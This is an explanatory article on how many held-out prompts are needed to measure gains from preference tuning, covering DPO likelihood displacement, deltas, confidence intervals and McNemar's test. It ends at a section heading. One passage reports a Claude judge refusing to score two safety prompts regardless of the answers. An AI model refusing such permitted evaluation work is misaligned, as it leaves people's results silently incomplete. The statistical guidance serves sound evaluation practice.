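# How many held-out prompts are needed to measure generalisation in preference-tuned models

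## What is measured when a preference-tuned model is tested on held-out prompts

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. To check whether it worked, developers usually test the model before and after tuning on held-out prompts (prompts they kept out of training) and see how much the score rises. They take a rise as evidence that the training generalised, meaning that the model learned a general way of answering, not just the prompts it trained on. Whether a rise supports that conclusion depends heavily on the number of prompts, but also on what the developers measured.

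### Preference tuning and its own scores

The data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. Professional annotators supply most of the labels. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes another source, ChatGPT users who sometimes see two responses side by side and click the one they prefer.

Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate model. It freezes one copy of the language model as a reference and adjusts another copy so that, relative to the reference, the preferred answer gains probability against the dispreferred one. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$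 and dispreferred answer $y_l$, training pushes up the margin

$$m = \beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is how far the log-probability of an answer $y$ has risen above its value in the reference model. The probability of an answer is $\pi_\theta$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the margin $m$ grows. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) counts a pair as correctly learned when the margin is above zero.

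The margin can grow while both answers become less likely, because it measures only the difference between them, so a growing margin does not necessarily mean the model's behaviour is improving. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −20, and training takes the preferred one to −25 and the dispreferred one to −40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, but the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers, and the pair contains no information about them.

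Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and they found cases where the probability shifted to harmful answers. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe prompts more often. The loss fell as intended, but the refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 74.4% to 33.4%. Google's Gemma-2B-IT dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the drops on test prompts were similar. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to favour one refusal over another, and some of the probability that the refusals lost went to compliance. Razin and colleagues add that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. A growing margin doesn't measure how the model behaves, so it isn't a warning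 sign either.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as training data. Displacement also persists with more training. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

Training metrics can mislead even when they are computed on held-out pairs. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked the ranking accuracy (how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability) and win rate (how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's) of Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, during DPO training. Both rose at first, but later the win rate declined while ranking accuracy and the loss on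 test pairs kept improving. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain that this can happen because the loss covers only the answers in the dataset, so a model can rank those better while shifting probability towards bad answers that no pair contains. The margin may also be a poor measure of the quality of new answers, since *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's built-in reward consistently generalises worse than a separately trained reward model.

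Evaluators therefore have to generate answers and score them. Using the training prompts for this would reveal displacement, because a judge would notice the missing refusals. But training adjusted the probabilities of particular answers to those prompts, so a higher score is equally consistent with the model learning a general habit and with it learning each prompt separately. Evaluators need prompts from outside the training set to distinguish the two.

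### From held-out prompts to a delta

Take an invented case, which will serve throughout. A team uses DPO to teach a model to ask for missing details when a request is vague. Before training it sets aside 20 vague requests. It keeps two checkpoints, that is, saved copies of the model's weights: one from just before preference tuning (the untuned model) and one from the end (the tuned model). Each checkpoint answers the same 20 prompts under the same settings. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another language model, scores every answer, preferably without knowing which checkpoint produced it. For each prompt $i$ the team subtracts the untuned model's score $u_i$ from the tuned model's score $t_i$, and the average of those differences is the delta:

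$$\text{delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i - u_i)$$

The team's judge gives only a pass or a fail, with these results:

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned model passes** | 10 | 1 |
| **Untuned model fails** | 4 | 5 |

Of the 20 held-out prompts, the untuned model passes 11 and the tuned model passes 14. The tuned model gained 4 prompts and lost 1, so the delta is 3/20, or +15 percentage points. The 5 prompts that one model passes and the other fails are the discordant pairs, so the discordance rate is 5/20, or 25%. The other 15 prompts each add zero to the sum of per-prompt differences.

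Because both models answered the same 20 prompts, neither could have drawn an easier set. Prompt difficulty largely cancels in the comparison, provided that roughly the same prompts are hard for both models, which is very likely when one is a tuned copy of the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the benefit of this pairing, which grows with the correlation between the two models' scores. If both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the measured difference without requiring more prompts (the paper's worked example says a third, which is an arithmetic error). To get this benefit, the team needs to keep the result for each prompt. The totals 11 and 14 would also fit 3 prompts gained and none lost, or 9 gained and 6 lost, and the strength of the evidence for an improvement differs a lot between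 these two cases.

The measured gain from preference tuning depends heavily on which earlier checkpoint is used as the baseline. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. The pretrained model beat the human-written summary 15.96% of the time. This rose to 36.07% after supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers, and to 58.09% after DPO on top of that. Preference tuning therefore added 22 percentage points. Measuring from the pretrained model would give 42, because that includes the gain from supervised fine-tuning.

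Judges can produce three sorts of data, and the right statistical test depends on which.

- **Pass/fail scores.** Each difference is −1, 0 or +1. For their safety task, Karouzos and colleagues used the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag, which is a pass/fail score under another name.
- **Graded scores**, say from 1 to 10. These register an answer that improved without crossing the pass mark. The price is a dependence on the judge's scale, where a step from 3 to 5 need not mean the same as a step from 7 to 9.
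- **Direct comparisons.** The judge sees both answers to a prompt and picks one, and the tuned model's share of picks is its win rate. No change now corresponds to 50%. If a judge in the invented case always chose a pass over a fail and tossed a coin otherwise, the +15 points would appear, on average, as a win rate of 57.5%.

A win rate can also be measured against a fixed opponent. Karouzos and colleagues compared each model's answer to a prompt with the same reference answer, in random order because judges can favour an answer for its position. Each model therefore gets a win or a loss on every prompt, and the delta can be calculated as it is for pass/fail scores.

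Zhang and Ranganath prove that, starting only from preference data, some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs. This is a good argument for win rates when the aim is simply to produce answers people prefer. The team with the vague requests has its own standard, which is whether the model asked for clarification, so it loses little by scoring answers as pass or fail.

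Judges make mistakes, but some of the error cancels when two checkpoints are compared. On their question-answering task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a GPT-5-nano judge agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (69–77%). On cooking questions, they also tried a stricter judge that penalised answers written in the style of an engineer. The DPO model's win rate dropped from 61.45% to 57.62%, but the supervised model it came from also dropped, from 60.08% to 57.06%, so the delta shrank by less than a point, from 1.4 to 0.6. The error cancels only if the same judge scores both checkpoints, and it doesn't cancel if tuning taught the model something that the judge wrongly rewards.

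### Which prompts the result is about

The team uses those 20 vague requests to estimate how much the model has improved on requests that users will send later. Miller formalises this by treating the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. The true delta is then the average improvement over the whole population, and the measured delta estimates it. A different 20 prompts would have given a different measured delta, and rerunning the same 20 might too, because models usually sample their answers with some randomness.

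Cai and Li likewise define one model's win rate over another as an average over a distribution of prompts, and they suggest that "a few tens of samples" are enough to estimate it. That is enough for a rough estimate. If the true win rate is 60% and the sample has 30 prompts, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 points, nearly as much as the 10-point margin above 50%.

Held-out prompts are often not drawn at random. When a team writes its own test prompts, they are at best a sample of the prompts that team would think of. It is better to collect one pool first and pick the held-out prompts from it at random, because they then at least represent the source of the pool.

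"It generalises" can mean different things depending on the population of prompts. The most modest claim, which a randomly chosen held-out set tests, is that this checkpoint improves on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

A stronger claim is that the checkpoint improves on prompts of another kind, and testing it requires such prompts. Rafailov and colleagues left this as an open question for DPO. The summarisation experiment by Karouzos and colleagues gives one answer. DPO raised the win rate on Reddit posts from 59.57% to 89.87%, a gain of 30 points, and the gain on news articles was 22 points, so almost three quarters of the improvement carried over. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the 31.78-point gap between the two final win rates and conclude that DPO over-specialises. However, the pretrained model already had a gap of 29.01 points, so most of the final gap probably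 reflects how hard the news task was for this model before DPO. Comparing the gains avoids this problem. The team should decide what counts as "another kind" before seeing the scores, because this is a judgement call. For example, if the training requests were about cooking, the team would have to decide whether vague travel requests count.

The strongest version of the claim is that this tuning method improves models in general. Testing on more prompts adds almost no support for it, because the tuned checkpoint is a single product of the method, and another training run with a different random seed might have turned out differently. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) made this point for BERT, an older language model, by releasing 25 separately trained copies: a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the procedure that produced it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) lists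 eleven checkpoints, one of which had a DPO stage, and warns against treating them as repeated runs of one recipe. That checkpoint's score is therefore only a single sample of the results DPO might produce.

### What a significance test can miss

For the claim about new prompts of the same kind, the delta may be due to luck in which prompts were drawn. A significance test quantifies this concern. Its terms are easiest to see in the example of tossing a coin ten times to find out whether it is fair.

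The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that there is no effect, such as that a coin is fair. For a prompt set, it is usually that the true delta is zero. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Nine heads in ten tosses has a p-value of 2.1%, counting results at least this lopsided in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common unfair coins are.

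The **significance level** is a threshold, usually 5%, that the tester chooses in advance. A result is significant if its p-value is below that threshold. When the null hypothesis is true, the false alarm rate is at most the significance level. In ten coin tosses, getting nine or ten heads, or nine or ten tails, is significant at the 5% level, but getting eight of either is not (p = 10.9%).

**Power** is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. If a coin is so badly bent that it lands heads 70% of the time, only about 15% of ten-toss experiments will give a significant result. In the other 85%, the tester would be wrong to report that the coin is fair.

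The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest real effect that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. With ten tosses, a coin's true chance of heads has to be about 92% for the test to detect the bias with that power. For a set of held-out prompts, the minimum detectable effect is a difference in scores, and Miller advises checking before the evaluation whether the set can test the hypothesis.

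## Which deltas a small prompt set can show, and how uncertain they are

When each prompt is scored pass or fail, a tuned model's delta on $n$ prompts is always a multiple of $1/n$. The team with 20 vague requests could have measured a gain of 10, 15 or 20 percentage points, but nothing in between.

| Prompts | Step (percentage points) | Possible deltas nearest to a true gain of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
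| 10 | 10 | 0 or +10 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 or +5 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 0 or +3.3 |
| 50 | 2 | +2 or +4 |
| 100 | 1 | +3 |
| 200 | 0.5 | +3 |
| 500 | 0.2 | +3 |

A 5-point gain on 20 prompts is a net change of one prompt, which a single lenient verdict from the judge can produce. Every measured delta is a multiple of 5 points, so if tuning truly adds 3 points, no set of 20 prompts can show that exact gain. The measured deltas would average 3 points only over many such sets.

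Large steps also lead to ties. Suppose one tuning method is truly 10 points better than another, and the resulting models differ on a quarter of the prompts. They will still tie on a set of 20 prompts about 12% of the time.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used supervised fine-tuning to train six versions of a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests, varying only the share of general-purpose data in the mix. They tested each version on 16 held-out requests, so each request changed the refusal rate by 6.25 percentage points. The six refusal rates took only three values: 100% three times, 93.8% twice and 87.5% once. They also measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests, using a set of 34. That rate rose from 5.9% to 11.8% when the share of general data went from 50% to 60%. The rise amounts to two prompts, but they hesitate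 to dismiss it as noise.

Graded scores have finer steps. If a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 10, the average over 20 prompts moves in steps of 0.05 marks, about half a percent of the scale. Pass/fail scores also get finer steps when several answers to each prompt are averaged. With $k$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the step is $1/(nk)$. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* by Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), a maths model answers 30 competition problems eight times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer moves in steps of 3.3 points, while the average score moves in steps of 0.4 points, consistent with 240 separate answers.

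A finer step between possible scores doesn't mean a correspondingly smaller error. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME, an American maths competition. With 30 problems, the step for such an average is only 0.7 points. Extra answers to the same problems reduce the error but add no new prompts.

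### The size of the sets in use

The public test sets for preference-tuned models have more than 20 prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 and the original Arena-Hard has 500, and both use a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, but its judge scores answers from 1 to 10. Sets that teams build for their own use are often much smaller, and the two in the Manacá project began at 16 and 34 prompts.

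| Set | Prompts | Value of one prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.12 |
| Arena-Hard (original version) | 500 | 0.2 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 1.25 if scored pass/fail |
| Manacá, harmful requests | 16, later 218 | 6.25, later 0.46 |
| Manacá, harmless requests | 34, later 184 | 2.9, later 0.54 |

The uncertainty of a score depends on the number of prompts used to calculate that score. MT-Bench has eight categories of ten questions, so a claim about its coding category rests on ten questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend analysing such subtasks separately, since having many prompts overall doesn't make the score for a small subtask more certain.

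The number of scored prompts can also shrink without anyone noticing. Menezes and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude as the judge for a Portuguese version of MT-Bench and later discovered that it had refused to score two of the six safety prompts, regardless of the model's answers. The safety averages in eight earlier result files therefore came from four prompts. A team should count only the prompts that received a score.

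### How far a score moves on the same prompts

Even with the prompts fixed, rerunning the test can change the number of correct answers by several. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine maths models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers. Their test sets included AIME'24, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and AMC'23, which has 40 worth 2.5 points each.

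They put the standard deviation between runs at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the distance between the best and worst run, because no standard deviation in their main results exceeds 9 points. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, its standard deviation was 0.3 points over only three runs.

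Noise of this size can easily be mistaken for improvement. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for three models they made by further training R1-Distill-1.5B. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs per model on AIME'24, the gains were 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points, each equivalent to less than one problem. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, gained 8.3 points on AIME'24 and 8.0 on the following year's problems, so the test could still detect a larger improvement. All four models were trained with reinforcement learning on maths rather than preference tuning, but the arithmetic of a 30-prompt set is the same.

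Hardware also affects scores. The same model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so a team should run both checkpoints on the same machines. All of this variation is in addition to the sampling error from the choice of prompts.

### An interval around the delta

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured value. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. The percentage it actually achieves is called its coverage.

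Miller recommends calculating the interval from the per-prompt differences. With $d_i = t_i - u_i$ for each prompt and $\bar d$ for the delta, the standard error and the interval are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

In the running example, four differences are +1, one is −1 and fifteen are 0. Their squared distances from the mean of 0.15 add up to 4.55, so the standard error is $\sqrt{4.55/380} = 0.109$ and the interval runs from −6 to +36 points. The result is compatible with tuning that made the model slightly worse and with tuning that fixed a third of all vague requests.

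Results with the same delta can also have different intervals. The interval runs from −1 to +31 points when 3 prompts are gained and none lost, but from −23 to +53 points when 9 are gained and 6 lost.

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. If the rates of gains and losses stayed the same, the margin would be ±9 points with 100 prompts and ±4 with 500. With 500 prompts, the measured delta can change in steps of 0.2 points, which makes it look much more precise than it is.

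### Whether the usual interval is too narrow

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent draws approximately follows under the central limit theorem. Miller considers this approximation adequate for any evaluation with "a large number of questions" and sees no need for the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the prompts many times with replacement to see how much the average varies. He doesn't define "large", but he applies the formula to a set of 164 questions and suggests that new sets should have at least 1,000.

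Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for thousands of prompts but argue that it fails below a few hundred. They tested it on simulated data, where the true pass rate is known. In each experiment they drew 100 true pass rates, generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 prompts), and checked how often various intervals contained the true rate. For a single model and 100 prompts, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse for smaller sets, and bootstrap intervals also fell below 95%.

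The normal interval is mainly a problem when scores are near 0% or 100%. For 10 prompts, again assuming that all true pass rates are equally likely, an exact calculation gives it a coverage of only 77%. Most of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 10 out of 10, which make up 18% of the results. The standard error at those scores is zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true pass rate. Coverage among the remaining scores is 94%. Near 0% and 100%, the interval can also extend beyond the possible range. Bowyer and colleagues show both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

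For one model's pass rate they recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927. With pass rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm \dfrac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100% and never has zero width. For the tuned model's 14 passes out of 20, it gives 48% to 85%, compared with 50% to 90% from the normal formula. A Bayesian interval has been found to do equally well. It assumes at first that every pass rate is equally likely, updates on the results, and keeps the middle 95% of the updated distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

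Calculating an interval for a delta requires a method for two models tested on the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation between the models. They weight each combination by how well it fits the four counts in the table of passes and fails, then take the interval from the weighted differences in pass rate. Their free Python library, bayes_evals, does the calculation. A simpler fallback ignores the pairing and treats the two pass rates separately. In the running example, it gives an interval of roughly −15 to +41 points, much wider than the one that uses the pairing.

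In their simulations, the paired Bayesian method comes close to the intended coverage on small sets, while the normal interval falls well short. However, they drew the two true pass rates independently, so the simulated models differ by 33 points on average, far more than most pairs of tuned and untuned checkpoints. When they set the two rates equal, the methods had very similar coverage. At differences of 3 and 8 points, which are realistic for preference tuning, the Bayesian method was again more reliable. But its intervals can be too wide on small sets when the true rates aren't spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

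Bonett and Price proposed a simple correction in 2012. It adds two imaginary prompts, one gained and one lost, and applies the normal formula (dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ in the variance). This changes the running example's interval from −6 to +36 points to −9 to +37. If the true rates matched the example, with 20% of prompts gained and 5% lost, the uncorrected interval would cover the true delta about 91% of the time on 20 prompts, and the corrected one about 98%.

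The choice of interval hardly matters for the team, because every version includes both zero and a very large gain. It would have mattered if the tuned model had gained 4 prompts and lost none. The normal interval for that result is +2 to +38 points, which excludes zero, while the corrected one is −2 to +39. That result also isn't significant under the exact form of McNemar's test, which the next section explains. Bowyer and colleagues are right that the normal interval is too risky on a few dozen prompts, and the alternatives take almost no extra work. The methods converge as the set grows, and at Miller's 1,000 questions they differ little.

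### Scores of zero

A score at the bottom of the scale is easy to misread. Before turning to supervised fine-tuning, Menezes and colleagues tried DPO on the first generation of their model, using preference pairs that the model had generated. The training metrics were nearly perfect, with a ranking accuracy of about 100%, but the tuned model refused 0 of 16 held-out harmful requests.

The normal formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the true refusal rate is certainly zero. But a model that refuses 10% of harmful requests still has a 19% chance of refusing none of 16. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, one can solve for the rate $p$ at which 16 failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

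$$(1-p)^{16} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 17\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% limit, since a rate can't be below zero. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 19%.

Whether 17% is low enough depends on the claim. The researchers wanted a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, and 0 refusals in 16 prompts is enough to show that they didn't get one. They also conclude that DPO changed behaviour "by zero", which 16 prompts can't establish, although the model also complied with all four of the training prompts they tried. If the untuned model had also refused none of the 16, the corrected interval for the delta would extend 15 percentage points either side of zero. With 0 refusals in 218 prompts, the size of their later set, the upper limit on the refusal rate would have been 1.4%.

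Perfect scores are also uncertain. Three of the six training mixes led to 16 refusals out of 16, but the true refusal rate for each could be as low as 83%. A high starting score also limits the delta that a prompt set can show. If the untuned model already passes 19 of 20 prompts, the largest measurable gain is 5 percentage points.

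## Testing pass/fail scores with McNemar's test

McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) is the usual significance test for pass/fail scores. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) calls it the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. It works equally well for comparing two checkpoints on the same held-out prompts.

The test uses the table of outcomes from the running example, with letters for the two counts that matter:

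| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned model passes** | 10 | $c$ = 1 (lost) |
| **Untuned model fails** | $b$ = 4 (gained) | 5 |

### Why only the discordant pairs count

The delta is $(b-c)/n$, so its long-run value is zero only if tuning gains prompts as often as it loses them. Under the null hypothesis of a zero true delta, each discordant pair is therefore equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a fair coin toss. Four of the team's five discordant pairs are gains. McNemar's test calculates how often five tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided.

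The other 15 prompts do not affect the p-value, because a prompt that both checkpoints pass or both fail is no evidence for either of them. They do affect the size of the delta, since they count towards $n$. With 4 gained and 1 lost, the delta is 15 percentage points on 20 prompts and 0.6 points on 500, but the p-value is the same. Adding prompts to a set makes the test more sensitive only because some of the new prompts will be discordant.

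### Three ways to calculate the p-value

The **exact** version works out the coin-toss probabilities directly. With $m = b + c$ discordant pairs, it adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one and doubles the sum to cover both directions:

$$p_{\text{exact}} = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{m}{i}\frac{1}{2^m}\right)$$

Five tosses can come out in 32 equally likely ways. One has no "lost" and five have exactly one, so the p-value is $2 \times 6/32 = 0.375$. If tuning made no difference, five discordant pairs would split 4–1 or 5–0, in one direction or the other, 37.5% of the time.

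The **chi-square** version, which is the original one, replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth approximation. It calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The team gets $9/5 = 1.8$, which corresponds to p = 0.18. The formula needs counts. With shares of prompts (20% gained, 5% lost) it would give 0.09, which is too small by a factor of 20.

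Some software subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it. This continuity correction brings the result close to the exact p-value (0.37 for the team), but computers can now calculate the exact value instantly, so the correction has little purpose. R's built-in function for the test still applies it by default.

The **mid-p** version starts from the exact p-value but counts only half the probability of the observed split itself. When $b$ and $c$ differ, this means

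$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{m}{b}\frac{1}{2^m}$$

For the team, the mid-p value is $0.375 - 5/32 = 0.219$. When gains outnumber losses, the mid-p value of a split always equals the exact p-value of the same split with one more prompt gained, so the exact p-value for 5 gained and 1 lost is also 0.219.

The three versions can disagree considerably when there are few discordant pairs:

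| Gained–lost | Chi-square | Mid-p | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 0.180 | 0.219 | 0.375 |
| 4–0 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5–0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6–0 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 7–1 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

The traditional advice is to use the chi-square version for large samples and the exact version for small ones, where sample size has to mean the number of discordant pairs. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, had 200 questions per dataset but still chose the exact version because some of their comparisons had few discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* (2017) uses mid-p below 20 discordant pairs and chi-square otherwise. This rule is sensible, but the paper's mid-p formula subtracts only half as much as it should and would give the team 0.297.

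### The smallest gain that can be significant

If all $k$ discordant pairs favour the tuned model, the exact p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^k$, the lowest possible for $k$ pairs. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so the exact test cannot reach the 5% level with five or fewer discordant pairs. The team has five, so its result could not have been significant however they split.

Yang and Wang (2026) ran into this floor in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave language models engineering problems about physically impossible designs, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load, and counted how often each model rejected the design. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 0 of 20 impossible beams with the original wording and 5 of 20 once the problems spelled out two assumptions. The exact p-value for this gain of 25 percentage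 points, with no losses, is 0.0625.

Each lost prompt raises the number of gains needed for significance. The table below gives the smallest significant splits of gains and losses under the exact test, with the delta for each in percentage points.

| Lost | Gained | Exact p | Delta, 20 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | +30 | +12 | +6 | +3 |
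| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | +35 | +14 | +7 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | +40 | +16 | +8 | +4 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | +45 | +18 | +9 | +4.5 |

The top row is the best case, where tuning breaks no prompts. Even then, a delta on 20 prompts must be at least 30 points to be significant. If tuning breaks one prompt, the minimum rises to 35 points. The bottom row has the same four-to-one split as the running example, so the team could expect that split with 60 prompts if the rates stayed the same.

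This gives a quick check on other people's results, because the two pass rates and the number of prompts are enough to tell whether significance was possible. Krazius and colleagues compared ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, on six datasets. For each dataset with a clear winner, they tested the best configuration against the runner-up, or against each runner-up if several tied. None of the eight comparisons was significant. But the winner led by only one question out of 200 in six of them, and by four in the other two. The exact test needs a lead of at least six, so none of the comparisons could have been significant with those accuracies. The absence of significant differences is therefore very weak evidence that the prompting techniques perform equally well.

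These thresholds apply to measured gains. A set of 100 prompts will not reliably detect a true gain of 6 points, because the measured gain will often be smaller than the true one and some prompts will usually change from pass to fail. Finding the number of prompts needed to detect a given true gain requires a separate calculation, which comes later.

### Exact or mid-p

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that nobody should use the exact version because it is too conservative. Its false alarm rate is well below the 5% that the tester agreed to accept, so it misses more real effects.

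The exact test's false alarm rate is below 5% because its p-value moves in large steps. With five discordant pairs, the two smallest possible p-values are 0.0625 and 0.375, so no result is significant and the false alarm rate is zero. With six pairs the rate is 3.1%, and with seven it drops to 1.6%, because 7–0 is significant but 6–1 is not. The rate is never above 5% and sometimes well below it, so its average over the possible numbers of discordant pairs is also below 5%. If the team's tuning made no difference and the discordance rate was 25%, the exact test on 20 prompts would give a false alarm 0.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for mid-p and 4.9% for chi-square.

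Fagerland and colleagues did this calculation for 9,595 scenarios, with an intended false alarm rate of 5%. They went through every possible table instead of simulating random data, so their results contain no sampling noise. They varied the number of pairs from 10 to 100, the shared pass rate from 0% to 100%, and how strongly the two outcomes were associated. A pair is any item tested twice, which for the team means a prompt.

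| Version | Average rate, 10–30 pairs | Average rate, 65–100 pairs | Highest rate in any scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 3.5% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.95% |

The averages make every version look somewhat more conservative than it would be in practice, because many scenarios have pass rates near 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are rare, but the ranking is still clear. The false-positive rate of the chi-square version slightly exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, while that of the mid-p version never exceeded 5%.

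Because the exact test is conservative, it also needs more data. To detect a true difference of 25 points with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for mid-p and 42 for chi-square. Fagerland and colleagues warn against planning a study with these averages because they depend heavily on the scenario.

One of their examples has about as many patients as the team's set has prompts. Doctors tested 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it, which gives p = 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p. The two p-values can also fall on opposite sides of 0.05 in larger samples. Among 161 cancer patients, 16 gained a complete response to treatment and 6 lost it, which gives p = 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p.

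Mid-p does not guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less. If the team had gained five prompts and lost none, mid-p would give 0.031, which is significant. But five fair coins all land the same way once in 16 attempts on average, so the false alarm rate with five discordant pairs is 6.25%. The rates that Fagerland and colleagues report stay below 5% because they average over all the numbers of discordant pairs that might have turned up, many of which have lower rates. The exact test keeps the rate at or below 5% for every number of discordant pairs separately. The 9,595 scenarios also don't prove that mid-p stays below 5% in every other scenario.

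The choice between the exact test and mid-p depends on whether the 5% limit on false positives should hold on average over many evaluations or for the particular number of discordant pairs the team has observed. For routine checks of new checkpoints, the average seems the more natural standard, which makes mid-p the better default. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of evaluation methods for medical AI, also notes that mid-p is often preferred for small and moderate samples. The exact test is safer when a false claim of improvement would have serious consequences. Fagerland and colleagues also studied an exact unconditional test, which guarantees the 5% limit and has nearly the power of the chi-square version. It takes the total number of prompts into account but is much harder to compute, and in 2013 they found it in only one commercial program.

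The team should choose between the exact and mid-p versions before seeing the results, since otherwise it can pick whichever gives the lower p-value. The choice rarely matters, because the two lead to different conclusions only when the result is one gained prompt short of the exact threshold, as with 5–0, 7–1 or 9–2. A conclusion that one prompt could change is fragile under any test. Reporting $b$ and $c$ along with the p-value lets readers apply the version they prefer.

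### Win rates and the sign test

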